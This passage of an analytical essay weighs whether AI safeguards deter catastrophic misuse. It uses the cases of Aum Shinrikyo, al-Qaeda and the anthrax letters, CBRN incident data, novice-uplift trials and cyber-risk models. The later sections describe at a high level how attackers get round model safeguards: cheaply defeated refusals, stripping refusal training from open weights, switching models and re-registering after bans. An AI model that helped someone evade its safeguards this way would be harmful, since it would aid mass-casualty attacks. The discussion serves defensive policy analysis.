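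Secrecy also restricted who could do the work. Aum gave the biological programme to a trusted senior member who had studied viruses, although the programme used bacteria. GSN's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." Money didn't get the chemical programme the expertise it needed either. When the sarin factory ran into trouble, Aum tried to recruit an experienced Russian engineer and failed.

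The chemist, working in a small laboratory with a few helpers, did better. Asahara's doctor later listed 12 chemical attacks between 1993 and 1995, three of which killed people. In an early failure, the attackers' truck caught fire and one of them was poisoned, surviving only because he received an antidote. In June 1994, Aum tried to kill three judges in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight other people instead. That December it murdered a man it suspected of informing on it. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and sending about 6,000 to hospital, although Danzig and colleagues think probably only a few hundred had serious physical injuries.

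In total, the group, which wanted to bring about Armageddon, killed 22 people, all with material made in its laboratory rather than in its $30 million factory.

### What Aum would put up with

Aum didn't behave like a business. Its members persisted through about five years of failures and accidents, with one long interruption, and improved their equipment. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, says the group "was not dissuaded by repeated failures".

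But difficulty, delay and the risk of being caught affected its choice of methods. The leaders often tired of a project when it became difficult and took up another. They decided not to order bacteria from an official collection, in case somebody traced the order to them. When they learned that equipment from a European company would take two months to arrive, Asahara told his followers to build their own, which broke down repeatedly. After the biological programme failed, he gave priority to chemical weapons. According to Bleek, he even suspected that Americans exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

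These decisions are examples of displacement, which did some good because several of the alternatives were worse for the group. A two-month delay mattered to Asahara because he kept demanding attacks at short notice, though it should hardly matter to a group prepared to work for years. A more patient leader would probably have waited for the better equipment.

There is little sign that anyone in the inner circle changed their mind. Aum was good at keeping people from losing heart during a long plot. When one member decided to leave in 1989, after seeing another die in an accident that Aum covered up, Asahara had him killed. A doctor who became depressed after helping to murder a lawyer and his family was kept in a tiny cell for a month, with videos of Asahara's sermons playing day and night. He told Danzig and colleagues that he came out trusting Asahara, and that none of the later violence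 troubled him. Another of the murderers ran away with $1.5 million of Aum's money, but he bargained with Asahara for part of it in return for his silence.

### Police who came for other reasons

Japanese police slowed Aum more than its own doubts did, often without knowing it. In October 1990 they arrested three Aum leaders for fraud over a land purchase. Aum expected a raid and removed all traces of its weapons work from the site, and the biological programme didn't restart until 1992. In 1993, neighbours complained about the smell from a Tokyo building where members were producing anthrax, and after the police visited, Aum moved the work to the countryside.

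The most important interruption came on 1 January 1995, when journalists reported that investigators had found traces of sarin production near Aum's headquarters. Japan had no law against making poison gas, so the police could not prosecute Aum for this alone. But Aum's leaders panicked and ordered members to destroy their stock of about 20 litres. In March they learned that a raid was coming and hurriedly made a new, much weaker batch for the subway attack. Danzig and colleagues think it would have killed more people if Aum had kept the original stock.

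The threat of a raid also prompted the attack, so police pressure weakened it but also made it happen sooner. Danzig and colleagues conclude that the police may not have deterred Aum but did disrupt it considerably. The disruption is encouraging for safeguards that detect people, since even light and clumsy policing led Aum to lose more than a year of biological work and its best stock of sarin.

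Aum was far richer and better trained than any lone extremist, yet it never made a biological weapon that worked. Its failure suggests that costs can leave mass attackers unable to succeed, but its persistence suggests that costs don't deter them as they would a thief, who would have given up long before the thirtieth failure. A developer could cite Aum as evidence for the narrower claim that a rich group without the right specialists struggled with biological weapons in the 1990s. It would be poor evidence about chemical weapons, where one good chemist was enough to kill people. Asahara's doctor believed that Aum would have mastered mass production within a few more years, though he was not an expert in manufacturing.

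### Al-Qaeda ran out of time

Al-Qaeda's leaders also wanted such weapons, and Harmouch (2025) argues in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* that they had both the will and the ability. In the 1990s the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan. A test in Cyprus reportedly found that the uranium was genuine, though that doesn't necessarily mean it could be used in a bomb. In Afghanistan the group built laboratories and recruited people with scientific training, including a Pakistani microbiologist and a US-trained Malaysian army captain. The American invasion in 2001 ended this work.

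Harmouch thinks intelligence agencies and soldiers stopped al-Qaeda by raiding its laboratories, killing its specialists and breaking up later plots, such as a planned chemical attack in Jordan in 2004. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting head of the CIA, who gives most of the credit to the American government, especially the CIA. Morell was praising his own agency, and Harmouch runs a consultancy that advises governments on terrorism, so both have some reason to stress what counterterrorism achieves.

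The invasion clearly stopped al-Qaeda's work in Afghanistan, but the work might have failed anyway. Aum had its own land and laboratories, a large fortune and years of lenient policing, and its biological weapons were still useless.

Al-Qaeda doesn't seem to have changed its mind either. Harmouch cites several publications since 2022 in which senior members call for such weapons. In June 2025, one of these members said that preparations for an attack bigger than that of 11 September 2001 were continuing. But threats can be published for free, so they are weaker evidence of commitment than the money the group spent in the 1990s. Some also don't express a wish to use the weapons. In 2023, al-Qaeda's de facto leader wrote that possessing them was essential, but using them would depend on what the enemy did.

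Rolf Mowatt-Larssen led the US government's efforts to find out what weapons al-Qaeda had. The Deccan Herald reports his view that the group's leaders were willing to wait years for a weapon that would cause mass casualties, and could easily have carried out small attacks if they had wanted to. If he was right, their ambition may have protected people for a time, because they passed up small attacks while they waited for a weapon they did not yet have. But a safeguard that added only a few months would probably not have discouraged them.

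### The insider

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI attributed the letters to a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

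Bleek calls the anthrax letters and Aum's programme the only two known attempts by anyone other than a state to make a biological weapon and spread it through the air. If the FBI was right, one person succeeded, while Aum had failed despite all its money. He would not have needed to raise funds or recruit anyone, because his job had given him the expertise and access.

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, has found a similar pattern in its databases of attacks and plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) reports that attackers generally have little chemical or biological skill, and that sophisticated biological cases are extremely rare and limited to crimes involving insiders. It also reports that ordinary criminals can carry out attacks at least as sophisticated as those of ideological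 groups. Devotion to a cause is therefore a poor guide to an attacker's competence.

The scientist may not have wanted mass casualties either. The FBI suggested that he hoped to revive support for a vaccine he had worked on. Aum's leaders wanted to kill huge numbers of people but didn't know how. None of these cases involved someone with both Aum's aims and the scientist's apparent abilities, which would be the most dangerous combination.

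### More than 500 plots

Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, introduced a database of 517 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) events from 1990 to 2017, most of them little known. According to START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, an event can be an attack, a failed attempt, a plot or the beginnings of one, as long as the motive was ideological. The attackers actually used a CBRN agent in 224 of the events (43%). Binder (2025) describes a newer database with 593 events up to 2024.

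A slightly earlier version of the newer database had 565 events, with the following casualties.

| Type of weapon | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 965 | 7,540 |
| Biological | 19 | 59 |
| Radiological | 0 | 50 |
| Nuclear | 0 | 0 |

This comes to fewer than 1,000 deaths in more than 30 years, about a third of the number who died on 11 September 2001. *Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, an older count, reports a similar total of 930 deaths in 390 incidents from 1970 to 2018. Chemicals caused all but nine of those deaths. Some of the chemical attacks were probably acts of war by insurgents, which START says researchers have too often grouped with terrorism.

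These databases probably miss many failures. Nobody noticed Aum's releases in 1990, and we know about them only because the police later arrested the people responsible. *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo* points out that there may be many unknown failures, but there are "no hidden successes" among mass-casualty attacks. The real success rate is therefore probably lower than the recorded one.

### Why terrorists use guns and bombs

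Most terrorists never try to use chemical or biological weapons. Ouvry, a company that sells protective equipment, counted 201,183 terrorist events over 49 years. Nearly half involved explosives and 32% involved firearms. Chemical weapons were involved in 344 (0.17%), and biological weapons in 36.

Attacks with guns and bombs are cheap and quick to prepare. Emilie Oftedal, a Norwegian researcher who studied the finances of 40 jihadist cells in Europe, estimated that about three-quarters of their plots cost less than $10,000. The attacks of 11 September were unusually expensive, at $400,000 to $500,000 according to the 9/11 Commission. That was still less than 2% of the cost of Aum's factory, and the attacks killed more than 100 times as many people as all Aum's chemical attacks. As a rule of thumb, Danzig and colleagues say that making a conventional bomb takes days, a chemical weapon weeks,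 a biological weapon months and a nuclear weapon years.

Terrorists may use ordinary weapons because they prefer them. Many want territory, negotiations or public sympathy, and a plague would get them none of these. Some may share the general revulsion at poison and disease. *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo* questions whether even a cult's willingness to commit mass suicide shows that it would attack outsiders. It notes that a mass suicide can be quick or impulsive, while a chemical or biological attack takes a complicated plan.

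The other possible explanation is that terrorists use guns because they can't make deadlier weapons. The distinction matters for AI because an AI system could make such weapons easier to produce, but that wouldn't make a group want territory any less.

Poisoning people on a small scale takes little skill, yet terrorists rarely do it, which is evidence that preference holds them back as well as difficulty. That preference may be practical rather than moral, since crude poisons usually kill fewer people than a bomb does. Aum and al-Qaeda are evidence that difficulty also limits terrorists, because both wanted far more destructive weapons than they managed to make. Aum is a slightly odd example, because its leaders were fascinated by exotic weapons for their own sake and also discussed plasma guns and giant mirrors in space.

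The two explanations also overlap, because a group's preference can depend on how difficult the alternatives are. A group that chooses bombs because they are the easiest way to kill people might switch to a biological weapon if one became as easy to make, while a group that finds using disease as a weapon repugnant would not.

Suppose there are 100 violent groups. Ninety would never use a biological weapon, eight would use one if it were as easy as a bomb, and two will try however hard it is. Today only the two try, and they fail. If AI removed the difficulty, ten groups would try, and some would succeed. The other 90 would still choose not to, so far fewer groups would try than could, but even ten attempts would be far too many with a weapon that could kill millions.

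These numbers are invented, and we can't use the databases to correct them, because the databases record only what groups did. It seems likely that most terrorists don't attempt mass-casualty attacks because they don't want to, and that most of those who do attempt them fail because such attacks are difficult.

### How much can a few cases show?

After the Tokyo attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such a weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that about 25 years have passed since then; no attack on the scale they feared has taken place. If such attacks happened once a decade on average, the chance of 25 years without one would be only about 8%, so the predictions were probably too gloomy. But if they happened once every 50 years, the chance would be 61%, so the absence of attacks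 is consistent with a risk that most people would still find alarming.

The evidence about serious biological programmes is even thinner. Aum and al-Qaeda both failed to make a working biological weapon. If we count them as fair tests of whether a well-funded group can make one, two failures in two attempts let us be 95% confident only that such a group's chance of success is below 78%. Even this assumes that the next group will resemble these two, but Aum's failures had a lot to do with Asahara, who promoted people for loyalty and spiritual achievement. Bleek warns that future groups may be less inept.

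START suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. The best evidence of deterrence would be a group that looked into biological weapons, decided they were too much trouble and used rifles instead. But unless a member talked or kept notes, researchers would know only about the shooting.

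## Whether AI removes the costs that safeguards add

Most of the evidence on how attackers respond to cost comes from a time when skill was scarce. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money but couldn't find out why its biological weapons didn't work, partly because it was afraid to ask an outside expert. An AI system can answer questions in private. AI therefore removes some of an attacker's costs while safeguards add others, and the danger depends on the net effect.

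Suppose a project would take a novice three years without AI, one year with an unguarded model and two years with a guarded one. The safeguards double the time the novice needs compared with the unguarded model, but the novice still finishes a year sooner than without AI.

AI also removes different obstacles for different attackers. For thieves, the main obstacle is a shortage of labour. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that for more than a decade, the shortage of skilled people made attackers choose between pursuing a few valuable targets and sending generic attacks to thousands. Researching a million victims for an hour each would take one attacker about 500 working years. If an AI agent could do each hour's work for ten cents, the same research would cost $100,000. Many tailored attacks would then come close to Herley's exception, the attack that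 costs nothing and is always worth making.

Someone planning a single act of mass murder gains little from being able to research a million people with little effort. A novice planning one mainly lacks skill, so AI's usefulness to them depends mostly on how much of that skill it can supply. A state already employs skilled people, so AI may increase its speed more than its ability.

### Novices in the laboratory

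*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on a series of tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

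Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people finished, the plausible effects of AI range from cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. A trial of this size would fail to detect a doubling more often than not. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

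Even an increase of 40% would add 800 deaths a year to Righetti's central estimate of 2,000 if it carried over to real attacks, which nobody has shown.

The models in the trial are also out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI systems and found that the systems had often given wrong advice. Some participants therefore failed because they had a bad plan, whatever their practical skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find more uplift. Their evidence is about the quality of the advice, and a novice would still have to carry it out.

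AI helps much more when the whole task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with only the internet answered about 5% of questions correctly, while those with AI answered just over 17%. The novices with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

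Written plans fall somewhere in between. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts drafted plans with or without a model that the company had not yet released. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had AI help. The model gave material uplift in only one of four weapon categories, and that category was not biology. After Amazon added safeguards, a retest found no material uplift in any category.

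Amazon counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. A model could give some real help without meeting that standard. Anthropic's smaller trial, in which AI more than doubled the scores for written plans, suggests that how much AI helps also depends on the model and the grading.

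These studies suggest that the AI of 2025 helped people acquire knowledge much more than it helped them acquire practical skill. This gives some support to the view that novices' lack of ability will continue to protect us, at least from weapons that someone has to make by hand. That support is weaker than it was a year ago, because bad advice explains part of what looked like a lack of practical skill.

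The participants were not determined attackers, either. The trial offered 156 hours of laboratory time, and 25 of the 153 people dropped out or missed too many sessions. An extremist might keep trying for a year, and we can't tell from an eight-week trial whether AI would matter more or less by then. We also can't learn from novices how much AI would help a trained biologist, who needs less help but could do more with it.

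### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Researchers can't ask novices to attack real companies, so the evidence on cyberattacks relies more on modelling. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the yearly damage from nine kinds of attack as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

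Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, the damage would more than double, to $20.7 million.

Each of the nine scenarios combines an attacker, a target and a method. The attackers span RAND's five levels, from an amateur who sends phishing emails to a leading state engaged in espionage. Murray and colleagues compare three levels of AI help: none, the best models of October 2025, and a hypothetical model that can do every task in two standard tests of hacking ability.

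The best models of 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most for the amateur phisher. But AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios.

Two pairs of scenarios test whether AI lowers barriers to entry. In each pair the attacker stays the same and the target changes from a small organisation to a large, better-defended one. If AI lowers the barriers, more attackers should move from small targets to large ones.

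| | Small target | Large target |
|---|---|---|
| **Ransomware gang: number of attackers** | Rises | Hardly changes |
| **Ransomware gang: successful attacks** | Rise a lot | Rise modestly |
| **State-level sabotage of infrastructure: number of attackers** | Rises less | Rises more, mainly with the hypothetical model |
| **State-level sabotage of infrastructure: successful attacks** | Rise more | Rise less |

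AI seems to help ransomware gangs attack more of the small companies they could already attack. For infrastructure, more groups try large targets, but successes against them increase by less.

This offers little reassurance about catastrophic misuse. The barrier we should worry about most is the one that stops amateurs from attacking a power grid, and Murray and colleagues left out scenarios of that kind because amateurs generally can't attack such targets. That was a sensible way to choose realistic scenarios, but it means their models were built on the assumption that the barrier holds and don't test it. They also left out scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference, so "seven out of nine" is not an estimate of the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

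The estimates are unreliable, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on them. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked an AI system to play five experts, and one human checked the answers. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the humans expected a far larger increase in damage, sometimes more than ten times what the simulated experts expected. The simulated experts may therefore have understated the danger. They also produced the two results in which AI reduced the damage, for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so left out some of the worst outcomes.

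The estimates are also a year old. The best models in October 2025 could do 55% of the tasks in one test and 12.5% in the other. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, so the hypothetical model is probably now the better guide.

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's capabilities, either by defeating its safeguards or by using a modified open model. Their models therefore account for how AI reduces an attacker's costs, but not for any costs that safeguards add.

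*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a larger panel of 272 experts. On average, they gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with pragmatic mitigations. But either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe, so a wave of fraud might qualify. The panel may also have been too pessimistic in general, since it gave 18 separate risks at least a 10% chance each without new mitigations. If the risks were independent, at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% likely.

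### Who gets caught

Developers' reports on misuse, such as Anthropic's case studies (2026), show that every kind of attacker already uses AI. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that lone attackers have used models to plan shootings and bombings, and that terrorist groups have used them in combat and for everyday work.

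The lone attackers used AI for attacks with guns and bombs, which terrorists have long preferred. This is mild evidence that many of them still avoid worse weapons by preference, though safeguards or the models' limits might also have kept them from using anything worse.

Case studies are a poor guide to how common each kind of attacker is, partly because some kinds are easier to catch than others. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters and ten patient extremists misuse a model, and the developer has a 50% chance of catching each fraudster but only a 5% chance of catching each extremist. It would catch about 500 fraudsters and have a 60% chance of catching no extremists. If it caught none, readers of its report might conclude that only fraudsters misuse the model.

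A developer also can't see what happens on other companies' models, or on open models that people run themselves. If it bans an extremist who never returns, it can't tell from its records whether he gave up or is getting the same help elsewhere.

Developers could still publish the data they have on how often people rephrase a refused request, how many open a new account after a ban, and how many weeks they keep trying. These figures would be more useful than case studies because they would be the first direct evidence of how long people who want dangerous help will work to get it from an AI system. However, they would cover only people the developer had noticed, and would miss anyone who went elsewhere.

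### The cheapest adequate route

If one model refuses an attacker, the attacker can try another way, as hijackers may have done after airports installed metal detectors. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between leading models. The relevant cost is therefore that of the cheapest route good enough for the attacker's purpose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project would take a determined novice 12 months with the best model and no safeguards.

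| Route | Months |
|---|---|
| The best-guarded model, whose safeguards triple the work | 36 |
| An equally good model whose safeguards take two weeks to defeat | 12.5 |
| The best open model available today, which is slightly less helpful | 15 |
| Waiting four months for an open model as good as today's best | 16 |
| No AI | 48 |

The novice chooses the second route, so the strongest safeguards in the industry do not slow him down. Making the first developer's safeguards twice as strong would not change that. If the second developer matched the first, the novice would turn to the open model and lose two and a half months. After that, strengthening the safeguards on closed models would not delay him any longer.

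Not everyone will look for the easiest route. Most of the vDOS booter's PayPal customers didn't switch to Bitcoin when PayPal cut the booter off, though changing payment method must have been easier than planning an attack. Safeguards on a popular model may stop many casual users even if a model with weaker safeguards is easy to reach, but a determined attacker is the most likely to look for one.

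Displacement also complicates the safety case, because Clymer and colleagues measure uplift against a world without the developer's AI system. If that world already contains a poorly guarded rival model, a new model adds little uplift, however weak its own safeguards are.

The AI company Reflection applied this reasoning to Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) released in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses the risk of releasing Beam relative to Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. In a study with 20 participants, neither model gave material uplift and the results were not statistically significant, but 20 people are too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

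The comparison makes sense for a single decision, because Kimi K3 would still have been available if Beam had been withheld. But if every developer reasons this way, small increases in risk can compound. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 10% over the one before, none would look dangerous compared with its predecessor, but together they would multiply the risk by about 2.6.

Open models also weaken the most promising kind of safeguard. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's tests, but *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that people who control a model's weights can cheaply remove the training behind these refusals. More importantly, someone who runs a model privately has no account that the developer can ban and sends the developer no requests to report. A model as large as Beam won't run on an ordinary laptop, though,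 so an attacker may still have to rent computers from a company that could do some monitoring of its own.

### How long the lead lasts

Open models are now only a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of task a model can complete.

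The gap between open and closed models is wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, the best open model on an index of cyber ability, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier.

These gaps may not last. Mozilla's figures suggest that the length of the tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. But trends based on so few models are unreliable, and a closed developer could pull ahead again with one release.

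A developer that puts safeguards on a dangerous new ability may have only three to seven months before people can get the same ability from an open model. That might be long enough to fix software flaws that the new model can find, but it is probably too short to prepare a country for an epidemic. It is also a short wait for people like al-Qaeda's leaders, who were reportedly prepared to wait years.

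The lag also changes how we should read the laboratory trial. If an open model is four months behind in December 2026, it is about as capable as the closed models of August 2026, which were a year newer than the ones Hong and colleagues tested. An attacker limited to an open model would therefore still have a better assistant than the trial's participants had. None of these lags were measured on biology specifically, so the gap there could be larger or smaller.

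### What the attacker loses by switching

The main reply is that the best-guarded models may also be the most useful, so an attacker who avoids them gets less help. There is some evidence for this. According to Mozilla, the top four models on a general index of ability on 1 September 2026 were all closed, and the next four were all open. Closed models can have monitoring and bans that open models can't, so attackers who switch to open models to avoid these safeguards usually get a weaker assistant.

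A slightly weaker assistant can make a long project much less likely to succeed. Suppose a plot depends on good advice at ten points. If the best model gives good advice 95% of the time, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting it at all ten. With a model that gives good advice 90% of the time, the chance falls to 35%. The attacker can reduce the difference by checking answers elsewhere, but a novice may not know which ones to check.

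The reply is weaker when the attacker moves between closed models. The cost of defeating their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold, while their usefulness probably varies far less. An attacker therefore benefits from switching to a slightly less capable model if its safeguards are much easier to defeat. Developers could remove this option if they all met the standard of the best-guarded models, without waiting for open models to improve.

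Even against open models, the reply holds only if the harm is beyond what they can help with. A state or an expert attempting something new may need the best model available, so safeguards on that model could delay them by months. But if today's open models can already help with a harm, safeguards on the best-guarded model do little more than make a determined attacker switch to an open one.
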